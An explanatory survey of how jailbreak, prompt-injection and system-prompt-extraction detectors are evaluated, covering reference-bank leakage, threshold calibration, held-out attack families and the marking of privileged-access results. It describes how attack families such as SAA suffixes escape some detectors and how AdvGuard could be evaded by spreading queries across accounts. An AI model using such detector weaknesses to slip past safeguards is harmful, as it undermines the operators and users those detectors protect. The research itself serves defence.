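MTK's bank contains 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it sorts them by distance from the new prompt and finds the average position of the k nearest benign ones:

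r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)/k

where m_j is the number of malicious prompts ahead of the j-th nearest benign prompt. Suppose k is 3 and the nearest references are, in order, benign, benign, malicious and benign. The benign prompts are in positions 1, 2 and 4, so r is 2.3. If three new malicious references land closer than any of these, the positions become 4, 5 and 7, and r rises to 5.3. An isolation forest, a standard method for spotting outliers, then flags prompts whose r values across the layers look unusual beside those of benign prompts.

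The malicious references are plain harmful requests and include none of the twelve jailbreak families. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 600 references from the PKU-SafeRLHF collection with prompts shaped like SAA, a jailbreak family that combines a template with an adversarial suffix. None of these prompts appeared in the SAA test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 references with other ordinary prompts from the collection. After each change, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold for a 5% FPR. Each cell gives the TPR on SAA, followed by the mean TPR on the other eleven families.

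| Reference bank | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.040 / 0.610 | 0.002 / 0.785 | 0.438 / 0.472 | 0.011 / 0.563 |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.000 / 0.555 | 0.002 / 0.789 | 0.357 / 0.417 | 0.009 / 0.559 |
| 200 SAA-shaped replacements | 0.706 / 0.564 | 1.000 / 0.727 | 0.324 / 0.095 | 1.000 / 0.492 |

On Llama-3, the SAA-shaped examples raised the TPR on SAA from 0.002 to 1.000, while the ordinary replacements left it at 0.002. The mean TPR on the other attack families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. Vicuna showed the same pattern. On Llama-2, the mean TPR on the other families fell by about as much with ordinary replacements, so the SAA examples probably did not cause that loss.

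Averaging over all twelve attack families would hide this trade-off. MTK's average TPR on Llama-3 rises from 0.720 to 0.750, which would make the detector look better, but only because the gain on one family outweighs a small average loss across the other eleven.

Adding examples of an attack doesn't always help, even against that attack. On Mistral, the SAA examples lowered TPR on SAA from 0.438 to 0.324 and on the other families from 0.472 to 0.095. Mistral also differed before the examples were added. SAA prompts had more malicious references ahead of their nearest benign neighbours than benign prompts did, whereas on the other three models they had fewer. The released Mistral version of MTK also compares a new prompt's activations with reference activations from a neighbouring layer, a quirk that Tehabsim and colleagues preserved.

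The original banks can also contain entries that happen to resemble the test attacks. MTK's bank for Llama-2 contained no SAA prompts, but it included three formatting errors from PKU-SafeRLHF that often ranked close to them. Across 50 random draws of the bank, the AUROC on SAA rose with the number of such errors (rank correlation 0.83), and replacing the errors with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC. The errors mainly affected the AUROC and had little to do with the low TPR at the 5% threshold.

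Removing exact duplicates also gives little protection when the test items are nearly identical to each other. The prompts in the released SAA set all share one harmful request and differ mainly in their suffixes. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore combined 850 different requests with SAA templates and suffixes. With the original bank, MTK caught 0.7% of these on Llama-3. It caught 96.9% when they removed the suffixes, so the suffixes had been preventing MTK from recognising the requests.

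### Layers and random seeds

A developer who tries every layer of a model and reports the one that best separates the test attacks has used those attacks, even if the detector never trained on them. To avoid this, Tehabsim and colleagues chose the probe's layer by cross-validation on the reference prompts, training on four fifths of them and scoring the remaining fifth, in rotation. The probe did well on these prompts, but its AUROC on SAA was only 0.586 for Llama-3. Another layer might have done better on SAA, but the higher score from choosing it for that reason would have been little evidence of how well the probe would detect the next unfamiliar attack.

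Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, also chose layers without using attacks. They trained a classifier at each layer to tell safe requests from plainly unsafe ones, and kept the layers whose classifier's accuracy exceeded a cut-off.

Even a random seed can be a setting. In MTK's code, the seed determines the reference bank, the sample of test attacks and the isolation forest. Tehabsim and colleagues ran 50 seeds for each model and ranked them by mean AUROC. The seeds in the released configuration ranked first for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna and second for Llama-2. If the four seeds had been picked at random, the chance of all four ranking in the top two would be about 1 in 390,000. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds, and the ranks can't show whether any selection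 used the test attacks or separate validation data.

Mean AUROC varied little between seeds, so the advantage in that metric was small, but it was much larger for some families. On Mistral, MTK detected every SAA prompt with the released seed, but its median TPR across the 50 seeds was 0.303. This TPR still ranged from 0 to 1 when Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the bank and kept the test prompts and the forest fixed.

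### Setting the threshold

If labelled attacks are available, a developer can pick the threshold that best separates them from harmless examples. This improves the accuracy or TPR on those attacks but leaves AUROC unchanged. The developer can instead set the threshold using only harmless examples.

This keeps the attacks out of the calibration data, but it works only if those data resemble what users will send. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied those thresholds to ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users.

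| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, a detector's real FPR could be as high as about 9% by chance. MTK's FPR was higher than that on all four models. On WildChat, a second set of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%.

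Part of the problem for MTK and the probe is a kind of leakage on the harmless side. Their benign references include 300 Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues kept those exact prompts out of the calibration data, but the remaining Dolly prompts were similar enough to the references to get low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. Thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK a lower FPR, so the small size of the calibration set was not the cause.

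Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the FPRs close to 5%, but the detectors then caught far fewer attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's mean TPR over the twelve families fell from 0.965 to 0.570. For nanoGCG, a suffix attack with 42 test prompts, it fell from 0.929 to 0.429. MTK's developers had reported 0.95 for this attack. With the earlier thresholds, MTK had falsely flagged nearly a quarter of real users' prompts.

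### High AUROC with almost no detection

Some attack families nearly escaped MTK at the corrected threshold even though their AUROC looked good.

| Target model | Attack family | AUROC | TPR at nominal 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | AutoDAN | 0.984 | 0.956 |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.002 |
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 0.114 |
| Llama-2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 0.034 |
| Mistral | DrAttack | 0.928 | 0.124 |
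| Vicuna | SAA | 0.850 | 0.026 |

AUROC and TPR can differ this much when an attack family's scores cluster. If the SAA prompts all had nearly the same score, higher than 92% of benign prompts, the AUROC would be 0.92. But a threshold that lets through 95% of benign prompts would also let through all the SAA prompts, giving a TPR of 0. With the bell-shaped scores of the earlier worked example, the same AUROC would give a TPR of about 0.63.

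The scores on Llama-2 do cluster this way. As the real FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, the TPR on SAA jumps from 0.114 to 1.000. A detector's result on such a family therefore depends heavily on small differences in the calibration data.

The problem extends beyond MTK. Among the 16 combinations of internal detector and target model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 0.20. At a 1% FPR, no internal detector averaged a TPR above 0.416. The perplexity filter, which had the lowest mean AUROC on three of the four models, caught every SAA prompt on those models except Vicuna at the same FPR.

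### Attack families kept out of training

Hopkins and colleagues tested their fine-tuned judge on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of lie, and it did much worse on the unfamiliar ones.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on detectors of attacks against AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. Each of their 4,047 recorded sessions contains the agent's transcript, its tool list and a log of the requests its programs made to the operating system. The researchers sorted twelve kinds of attack into seven families.

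In the first test, every attack family appeared in both the training and test data. In the second, one family at a time was held out of the training data, along with harmless sessions from the same hosts. Some of the detectors were language-model judges with labelled examples in the prompt, and the held-out family was removed from those examples too.

Ten detectors averaged an AUROC of about 0.93 across the twelve kinds of attack when all the attacks were familiar and both sources of evidence were available. On held-out families, the best detector of each of four types scored between 0.81 and 0.92. These figures average over different things, so the gap between them shows only roughly how much performance drops on unfamiliar attacks.

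Examples of other attacks can still help a detector catch a new one. King and colleagues took a prompt that already described common threats and added labelled examples from the families that were not held out. This raised the AUROC of three untuned judges on the held-out families by 0.082 to 0.209. With MTK, however, examples of SAA mostly made other families harder to catch.

Liang and colleagues trained their detector, LoD, without any attack examples. LoD is for models that accept images as well as text. They trained its layer classifiers on ordinary safe and unsafe requests, then trained a second network to reproduce the pattern of layer scores from safe requests. LoD flags any input whose pattern the second network reproduces badly. On three models and five attacks, its AUROC was never below 0.9997.

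Other detectors in the same test varied much more. On LLaVA, GradSafe scored 1.000 against one attack and 0.056 against another. Reversing the sign of GradSafe's score would raise the second result but lower the first. GradSafe's average over the five attacks, 0.730, does not show this difference.

### When the held-out family resembles the others

In one case, a detector seemed to perform no worse when attack families were held out. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which is built to catch users who try to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. The researchers tested it on four attack families, each time leaving one out of training and validation.

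| Held-out family | Share of attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LeakAgent | 100% | 0% |
| PLeak | 99.9% | 0% |
| PromptFuzz | 100% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 100% | 0% |

The mean recall (another name for TPR) was 99.98%. Each test had about 1,000 attack samples and 1,000 harmless ones, so the lowest result corresponds to one missed attack. Even with zero false alarms in 1,000 harmless samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

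AdvGuard builds a graph of a user's queries, linking each query to the most similar earlier one if the similarity is high enough. Its final classifier receives only the strength and arrangement of these links, not the text of the queries. Of the four attacks, one paraphrases, one optimises against stand-in models, one trains an attacking agent, and one mutates existing prompts. But all four try many variations on one request, which produces a growing cluster of similar queries.

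The result is good evidence that the classifier doesn't depend on the wording of a particular attack. It is much weaker evidence about attacks that don't form such clusters, because the four tests are nearly identical in that respect. If a fifth family extracted the prompt with a handful of unrelated questions, the classifier could miss every attempt, and nobody could have predicted this from the four results.

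Other results from Nayan and colleagues support this reading. In tests with ordinary conversations mixed in, AdvGuard already caught every attack with a simpler filter that looks for clusters with unusually high total similarity. The graph classifier then reduced false alarms. Both stages need a cluster of at least 30 queries. Until a cluster reaches that size, AdvGuard relies on a separate classifier that reads each query by itself. That classifier alone caught only 69% of attacks in the conversation tests, though it caught at least 95% in five other tests.

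Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could spread their queries over several accounts or rephrase them systematically, but argue that this would make extraction slower and more expensive. AdvGuard's designers also chose the similarity threshold, the minimum cluster size and the interval between checks by comparing results on attack queries. If that comparison included queries from an attack family, the family would still have influenced these settings even if it were left out of the classifier's training data.

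The rest of the test set-up can affect results more than whether the attack family is new. When Nayan and colleagues hid attack queries in streams of harmless ones, AdvGuard's recall ranged from 91.1% to 100% and its FPR reached 3.4%. Some of these results are worse than those on the held-out families, where the classifier received complete graphs, with equal numbers of attacks and harmless samples.

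LoD's five attacks may also share a trait. Each disguises a harmful request, but Liang and colleagues found that the harm still partly showed up in the model's intermediate layers, where the attacked inputs' scores fell, on average, between those of safe and unsafe requests. This trait is more useful for detection than a cluster of similar queries, because a jailbreak has to carry a harmful request in some form. An attack that also hid the request from the intermediate layers would be a harder test.

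The names of attack families don't reliably show how different the attacks are. Three of the twelve families in Tehabsim and colleagues' test are versions of PAP, a method that rephrases requests persuasively, and differ only in which model did the rephrasing. A detector trained on two of them would have little left to learn about the third. King and colleagues used broader groups, putting three ways of stealing credentials or other data into one family, so a detector tested on one of them had not trained on any of the three.

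Even well-separated attack families can share features that come from how researchers collected the data. King and colleagues recorded all their original sessions with one agent program, then tested the detectors on 592 sessions from another. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, had scored 0.874 on held-out families but 0.662 on the new program, even though its training data now included those attack families. King and colleagues traced the drop to one feature, the number of temporary files in a session. The first program created temporary files in every session, while 57% of the sessions from the second had none.

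## How do papers and competitions mark or exclude privileged results?

When detectors have unequal access to the model, a paper or competition can list the privileged results alongside the others without comment, mark them, list them separately or leave them out. The choice affects what readers can infer from the table.

### A table with no marks

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a jailbreak detector called FJD, which uses the probability that the target model gives to the most likely first token of its reply. This probability tends to be lower for jailbreak prompts. To widen the difference, FJD puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt. It also divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature, because some models gave the most likely first token a probability close to 1 for every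 prompt.

The main comparison lists FJD with three older detectors and a version of FJD that omits the instruction. The AUROCs below are for AutoDAN jailbreaks against Llama2-7B. The last column is not in the published table and follows from how each detector works.

| Detector | AUROC | What it needs from the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.817 | Nothing, if another model does the scoring |
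| SmoothLLM | 0.820 | Written replies to ten altered copies of the prompt |
| GradSafe | 0.803 | Gradients, and therefore the weights |
| First-token confidence | 0.887 | Probabilities for the first token of the reply |
| FJD | 0.958 | The same probabilities, with an instruction added to the prompt |

The published table has no column, symbol or note about access. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues describe perplexity detectors as using an auxiliary model, but their formula for the perplexity baseline does not name the model. On one group of hand-written jailbreaks, the baseline's AUROC is between 0.49 and 0.53 for all six target models. This is consistent with using a single outside model to score the prompts, but doesn't prove it.

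Chen and colleagues show the difference in access only in a separate test on ChatGPT-3.5, where GradSafe has a dash instead of a score. They explain that GradSafe needs gradients, while FJD can get the probabilities it needs through ChatGPT's API. In a later table, they also use a dash for SmoothLLM's false positive rate, but there they omit the number because they assume it is zero.

A reader who knows how the detectors work can still judge whether greater access to the model could explain a lead. It can't explain FJD's lead of 0.155 over GradSafe, because GradSafe needs the model's weights, and anyone with the weights can also compute the probabilities FJD uses. It could explain FJD's lead of 0.138 over SmoothLLM, which gets only written replies. The GradSafe comparison may still be uneven, because Chen and colleagues chose FJD's temperature by its detection results on training data, which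 requires labelled jailbreaks.

Attack examples matter more for FJD-LI, a version of FJD that learns its instruction instead of using a handwritten one. Chen and colleagues trained it on half of their GCG and AutoDAN prompts, then listed its results beside those of the older detectors on AutoDAN and on Cipher, an attack not in the training set. Averaged over three target models, FJD-LI beat FJD by 0.100 on AutoDAN and by 0.042 on Cipher, although FJD had about the same room for improvement on both. In the caption, Chen and colleagues claim better detection "even when faced with unseen data", but they identify Cipher as the unseen attack only in the main text.

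The claim in the main table's caption that FJD "outperforms the baseline in all attacks and LLMs" is also wrong. On Guanaco-13B, the perplexity detector beat FJD on AutoDAN, 0.770 to 0.747. If an outside model computed the perplexity, this is one of the table's more informative results, because the winning detector needed nothing from the target model.

Bold type can mislead in a similar way. In the test that includes ChatGPT-3.5, all six bold scores belong to FJD. One of them, 0.9432, beats SmoothLLM's 0.9425 by much less than the variation of 0.0089 printed with FJD's score. A company whose API returns only text can't run FJD, but could run SmoothLLM if it can make ten extra queries per prompt. Bolding the best score at each level of access would have pointed that company to a detector it could use.

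Chen and colleagues published a table of each detector's extra model runs and total time. FJD took 396 seconds, compared with 394 for the model with no detector and 1,568 for SmoothLLM. They could have listed each detector's access to the model in the same format.

### Stars, letters and shading

The simplest way to mark a privileged result is with a star and a footnote. In the misleading table built earlier from Wang and colleagues' results, Binoculars' score could have a star and a note that the source model did the scoring, so that a teacher would know not to expect that result. Readers would also need Binoculars' score with the surrogate to see how much lower it was.

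*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) uses several marks in one ranking. WMT is an annual conference that runs a translation competition, whose rules divide entries into two classes. A constrained system must use only publicly available training data and models, have at most 20 billion parameters, and have its weights released under an open licence. All other systems are unconstrained, including those whose developers do not disclose their training data.

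Constrained and unconstrained systems appear in the same ranked lists, with the unconstrained ones shaded gray. A triangle marks systems whose translations the organisers collected themselves. [M] marks models that may have done worse because the organisers gave every model the same general instructions.

When someone copies the table as plain text, the triangle and the letter remain but the shading disappears. The column of model sizes can't replace the shading, because a small model may still be unconstrained if its developers used private data. A star can be lost just as easily when a later paper copies the score, especially if the explanation is in a footnote. A mark in the detector's name, such as "Binoculars (source model)", is harder to lose.

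The class also affects which systems people evaluate. The organisers could not have people check every entry, so they first selected the eight constrained systems with the best automatic scores. They then added the best remaining systems of either class until they had 18. The table shows part of the list for English to Egyptian Arabic, where a lower rank score is better.

| System | Class | Rank score | Selected for human evaluation |
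|---|---|---|---|
| AyaExpanse-32B | Unconstrained | 8.4 | No |
| ONLINE-W | Unconstrained | 9.0 | No |
| AyaExpanse-8B | Constrained | 9.7 | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Unconstrained | 10.7 | No |
| CommandR7B | Constrained | 11.3 | Yes |

These marks cover only the kinds of access named in the rules. Kocmi and colleagues note that some participants trained their systems with GEMBA-ESA, one of the automatic metrics behind the ranking, as a reward. This could inflate their scores, but no mark identifies the systems. The official results rely on human evaluation wherever it is available.

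Tehabsim and colleagues put "Not a ranking of detectors" in the caption of their cross-detector table because they had ported or adapted some of the detectors. The table includes both a perplexity filter and detectors that read the target model's internals, but the warning doesn't concern this difference in access.

### Reference rows and "upper bounds"

A reference row shows a result for comparison but is not part of the ranking. Researchers often call it an "oracle" if the method uses information that no real user would have, or an "upper bound" if they believe no other method could beat it.

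Security researchers title many surveys *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge". The *SoK* on prompt security, which is separate from the *SoK* on guardrails, includes an upper bound. It tests ABJAttack, a jailbreak method in which an assistant model helps write the prompt, on 100 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B. Success rates with four different assistants ranged from 27% to 61%. An oracle that picked a successful assistant for each request, whenever there was one, would have reached 88%. No rule for choosing among the four could do better on these recorded attempts, so an attacker who chose an assistant for each request could gain at most 27 percentage points over always using the best one.

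A detector that uses the source model does not provide a bound of this kind, because its formula may fall far short of the best possible detector. RelPPR, for example, did worse with the source model than with a surrogate. If Wang and colleagues had labelled its source-model score an upper bound, its surrogate score would have exceeded that bound.

Calling a result an "upper bound" could also discourage work on better methods. If a paper uses that label for the score likelihood gets with the source model, readers may conclude that no surrogate-based detector can exceed it, but RelPPR did in the same experiment. A plain description such as "with source-model probabilities" gives the same information without the false claim.

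### Access columns

An access column shows what model access each detector in the table requires. The guardrail survey *SoK* classifies guardrails by six properties, including "applicability", which is whether a guardrail works on a black-box model or needs white-box access. Someone who rents a model through an API can use this to rule out guardrails they can't run.

A column that labels detectors only as white-box or black-box hides important differences. Under a broad definition, GradSafe and FJD are both white-box, but only FJD could run on ChatGPT-3.5. Naming the signal each detector uses, such as "gradients" or "first-token probabilities", would show this difference.

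The column also has to describe the version that the researchers ran. The prompt-security *SoK* lists its perplexity filter as white-box because the filter scores the target model's candidate replies with that model's own probabilities. The paper it cites for the filter instead uses an auxiliary model to check incoming prompts. The two versions share a name but need different access, so copying the label from one paper to another would be a mistake.

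RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist adversarial examples, has an extra-data column that shows whether developers trained each classifier on images beyond the standard training set. Classifiers with and without extra data share one ranking, so readers who want to compare only those trained on the standard set have to filter the list. The leaderboard shows how a classifier scores without the extra images only if its developers submitted that version too.

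### Separate blocks and tables

Separate blocks or tables, such as those for Wang and colleagues' black-box and white-box results, discourage readers from comparing scores across levels of access.

The prompt-security *SoK* divides its table of target models into three blocks: black-box models under 16 black-box attacks, white-box models under the same 16 attacks, and white-box models under four attacks that require white-box access. Here "black-box" and "white-box" refer to how much access attackers and defenders have to the target model. The six black-box models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the five white-box models are smaller ones that the researchers ran themselves.

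Under the same 16 attacks, the black-box models gave harmful answers 26.5% of the time and the white-box models 36.8%. But the white-box models also answered harmful requests more often when asked directly (36.0% against 10.3%). The survey therefore separately counts cases where a model answered safely before an attack and harmfully after it, which made up 20.4% of cases for the black-box models and 21.2% for the white-box models.

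The difference is −0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 1.3. To calculate the interval, the researchers randomly drew 100 prompts from the original 100, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times. They used the same draw for both groups, so an unusually easy or hard set of prompts affected both. But they kept the models fixed, so the interval doesn't measure how much the difference might change with other models.

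The survey does not attribute differences between the groups to access alone, because the models also differ in size, safety training and the policies of the companies that serve them. This caution would apply even if the interval had excluded zero, since that would show that the groups differ but not what caused the difference.

The survey's table of defences is also divided by access. These defences are meant to stop harmful answers, and the figures below are the percentage-point reductions in attack success rate.

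| Defence | Access needed | Reduction on black-box models | Reduction on white-box models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Black-box | 23.8 | About 35 |
| Input filter | Black-box | 16.8 | 30.5 |
| JailGuard | Black-box | 10.0 | 20.3 |
| SmoothLLM | Black-box | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| PrimeGuard | White-box | Not tested | 31.0 |
| GradSafe | White-box | Not tested | 1.3 |

On the same models, the output filter did better than PrimeGuard by about four points. Someone who ignored the blocks might instead compare PrimeGuard's 31.0 with the output filter's 23.8 and conclude that white-box access added about seven points. All the black-box defences achieved larger reductions on the white-box models, partly because attacks on those models succeeded more often to begin with. The white-box tests also included the four extra attacks.

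Readers can see this only because the researchers ran the black-box defences on both groups of models. Otherwise, the blocks would still prevent a bad comparison, but readers would have no better one to make. The output filter's lead doesn't make it the better choice, because it lowered the white-box models' accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 34.0 points, compared with 4.0 for PrimeGuard.

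### Separate tracks

A competition can set the access rules before anyone builds a detector. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to detect hallucinations in model-generated translations, paraphrases and definitions. It defines hallucinations as fluent outputs that contain incorrect or unsupported information. In the model-aware track, participants also received the name of the publicly available model that produced each output, so they could run it themselves. Participants in the model-agnostic track did not have access to the model.

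Each track had its own ranking by accuracy, with ties broken by how closely a detector's probabilities matched the share of human annotators who saw a hallucination. Each ranking therefore compares detectors that had the same permission to use the source model. As in the two tracks of Aletheia's Quest, a detector that was allowed to use a model didn't necessarily use it.

The rankings can't show how much access to the source model helped. The organisers ran the same baseline in both tracks, and it never uses the source model. It prompts Mistral-7B to judge whether the context supports the output.

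| Method | Accuracy, model-agnostic | Accuracy, model-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always answer "not a hallucination" | 0.593 | 0.633 |
| Mistral-7B baseline | 0.697 | 0.745 |

The baseline scored 0.048 higher in the model-aware track, even though it had no more information there. Different models produced the outputs for the two tracks, and a smaller share of the model-aware outputs were hallucinations. If a team scored 0.05 higher in that track, the gain could come entirely from the difference in test items. To measure the benefit of access, both tracks would need to use the same outputs.

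MLPerf, a family of speed benchmarks for machine-learning hardware and software, has closed and open divisions, and its organisers publish the two sets of results separately for a similar reason. In the closed division, entrants must use a model equivalent to the reference model, so the results compare the hardware and software running it. In the open division, entrants may change the model, so a faster result could come from a better chip or from a model that is easier to run.

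### Leaving privileged results out

*DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) takes the strictest approach. It tests detectors on text from GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM-2-bison, Claude-instant and Llama-2-70b without using the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. It excludes watermarking, which requires control over how a model writes, because detectors in practice often have no access to the source model. Detectors that need token probabilities get them from GPT-Neo-2.7B. Wu and colleagues still call these detectors "white-box", but here the term describes the type of method, not its access to the source model.

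This design has a clear advantage for a teacher, because no detector's score depends on access to a source model that the teacher couldn't get. But the detectors still have unequal help, since two of them revise or continue the text with GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model than GPT-Neo-2.7B.

The benchmark also puts classifiers trained on labelled examples in the same ranking as zero-shot detectors such as Binoculars. The overall score averages 13 columns, four of AUROC and nine of F1. F1 combines the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags with the share of flagged texts that are AI-written. The next table separates domains that were in the classifiers' training data, such as news or reviews, from unfamiliar ones.

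| Detector | Familiar domains, F1 | Unfamiliar domains, F1 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 99.75 | 83.00 | 93.02 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 99.34 | 75.97 | 91.71 |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.87 | 77.20 | 91.49 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 97.44 | 76.14 | 90.59 |
| Binoculars | 78.25 | 77.47 | 79.61 |

All four trained classifiers beat Binoculars by at least 19 points on familiar domains, but three of them lose to it on unfamiliar ones. All four lead by at least ten points in the overall average, which hides how much their lead depends on training examples from the same domain.

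Excluding white-box results also hides how much room for improvement is left. Fast-DetectGPT averaged only 55.33 in DetectRL, possibly because its surrogate, GPT-Neo-2.7B, is a poor substitute for the models that wrote the texts, or because the benchmark's paraphrasing and deliberate misspellings removed the signal that Fast-DetectGPT needs. Llama-2-70b's weights are public, so Wu and colleagues could have scored its texts with Llama-2-70b itself and reported the result as a reference row. A much higher score would have suggested that a better surrogate could help, while a similar one would have suggested that the problem was Fast-DetectGPT itself.

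## How should detectors with different access be compared?

Readers can see from a star or a separate table that two detectors had different access, but not how much difference it made. Measuring that takes more runs on the same items. A full comparison has eight steps:

1. Name the user and list what that user can see.
2. List what each detector takes from the model, which data its developers used and which helper models it runs.
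3. Run every detector at every level of access it supports.
4. Give all the detectors the same training attacks and the same calibration data.
5. Keep whole attack families out of training and tuning.
6. Set thresholds for a low false positive rate, and report the rate that results on new harmless items.
7. Limit every detector to the same computing time.
8. Rank detectors only against others with the same access.

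### The user and the list of access

The right test depends on who will run the detector. King and colleagues specify an auditor who examines one finished session of an AI agent, with access to its transcript, its tool list and the log of system calls (the requests its programs made to the operating system). This auditor could not use AdvGuard, which links many queries from one user, or a probe, which needs the agent's activations.

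A comparison should also list the extra models and training examples each detector used. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), which proposes a correction to the token scores of existing text detectors, calls its setting strictly black-box. Every baseline scores text with GPT-2, but Fast-DetectGPT also uses the larger GPT2-XL. The correction contains four numbers learned from text generated by models such as GPT4All and Llama-2-70b. The paper discloses these differences, and none of them breaks the black-box rule. But a reader who saw only the label "black-box" in a results table would not know that Fast-DetectGPT used an extra model or that the corrected detectors had learned from examples.

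### Two detectors, four runs

In this invented example, students have used rewording tools to disguise 500 AI-written essays, and each disguised essay counts as an attack. Detectors A and B can both run on the text alone, with a surrogate, or with the source model. At a 1% FPR, they catch the following numbers of essays.

| | Text only | With the source model | Access gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 210 (42%) | 330 (66%) | 24 points |
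| Detector B | 260 (52%) | 300 (60%) | 8 points |
| A's lead over B | −10 points | 6 points | |

B does better when only the text is available, and A does better when the source model is also available. Suppose a paper reports A's result with the source model alongside B's text-only result from an earlier study. Its table would show A at 66% and B at 52%, but a teacher who chose A on that basis and had only the text would catch 50 fewer essays than with B.

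The 14-point gap splits in two ways:

66 − 52 = (42 − 52) + (66 − 42) = −10 + 24

66 − 52 = (66 − 60) + (60 − 52) = 6 + 8

In each line, the first number is the difference between the methods and the second is the gain from access to the source model. The first line uses the difference when neither method has access, and the gain is A's. The second uses the difference when both have access, and the gain is B's. The two splits would be identical if both methods gained the same amount from access, but A gains 24 points and B gains only 8, so the splits differ by 16 points.

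Those 16 points come from combining A's method with the source model, so neither accounts for them alone. Averaging the splits gives −2 for the method and 16 for access, but that average doesn't describe any run, since a user either has the source model or doesn't. The teacher needs the text-only column, and a company checking for its own model's writing needs the source-model column.

King and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on ten detectors of attacks against agents. They ran each detector with the transcript and tool list alone, with the system calls alone, and with both. The table gives three detectors' ranks among the ten on held-out attack families, followed by their AUROCs.

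| Detector | Transcript and tools | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 6th (0.688) | 1st (0.922) | 9th (0.791) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 1st (0.722) | 3rd (0.882) | 1st (0.920) |
| TabPFN | 10th (0.633) | 4th (0.777) | 3rd (0.874) |

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious instructions in web pages, compares rankings across different views of a page using Kendall's tau. This statistic is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. For King's ten detectors, the ranking on system calls and the ranking on both kinds of evidence agree on 29 pairs and disagree on 16, so tau is 0.29. Half of the disagreements involve Llama-3.1-8B, and a few others are between detectors only about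 0.01 apart in one of the rankings.

Llama's result complicates the last step of the protocol. Llama scores 0.791 with both kinds of evidence but 0.922 with system calls alone, and someone who has both can still use only the system calls. Each detector should therefore enter the ranking in the best version that its level of access permits, which would practically tie Llama with Qwen2.5-7B for first place. Researchers have to pick that version on validation data, though, because picking it by its test score would be another way of tuning on the test attacks.

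### The same attacks and harmless examples

Detectors that can learn from examples of attacks should all learn from the same examples. A zero-shot detector can't use them, which fairly counts against it if the intended user would have such examples. If the user would have none, the trained detectors were tested in an idealised setting and belong in a separate ranking.

Results on held-out attack families are easiest to interpret when little else changes. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the material an agent reads. It uses two sets of injected tool outputs, one made with three attacks and the other with five attacks not used in the first. Both sets come from the AgentDojo benchmark, so a drop in detector performance from one to the other should mostly reflect the change of attack.

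In *Gate AI*, a vendor's preprint on a prompt-injection and jailbreak detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) measured a narrower kind of leakage. They cross-validated the detector twice on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. The first pass split the samples at random, and the second kept together prompts that had the same parent prompt or were near-duplicates (sharing roughly 80% or more of their combined text fragments). A drop in score from the first pass to the second estimates how much the detector benefited from close copies. This doesn't replace testing on a held-out family, since two prompts made by the same method can easily share less text than that.

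### The threshold and the realised rate

Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold for a target false positive rate (FPR) α at the 1 − α quantile of the scores on harmless calibration items. For a 1% target, 1% of those items score above the threshold. The realised FPR is the share of separate harmless items that score above it.

A threshold set on harmless calibration items can miss its target false-positive rate even when the harmless test items come from the same source. With 1,000 calibration items, only ten lie above a 1% threshold, and the true rate could easily be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 10,000 items, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The misses can be much larger when the calibration data comes from a different source than the user's items, as the jailbreak tests on real users' prompts showed.

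Every row should report the detector's realised false positive rate. If one detector flags 1.8% of harmless items and another flags 0.6%, some of the difference in their true positive rates comes from the first detector's looser threshold.

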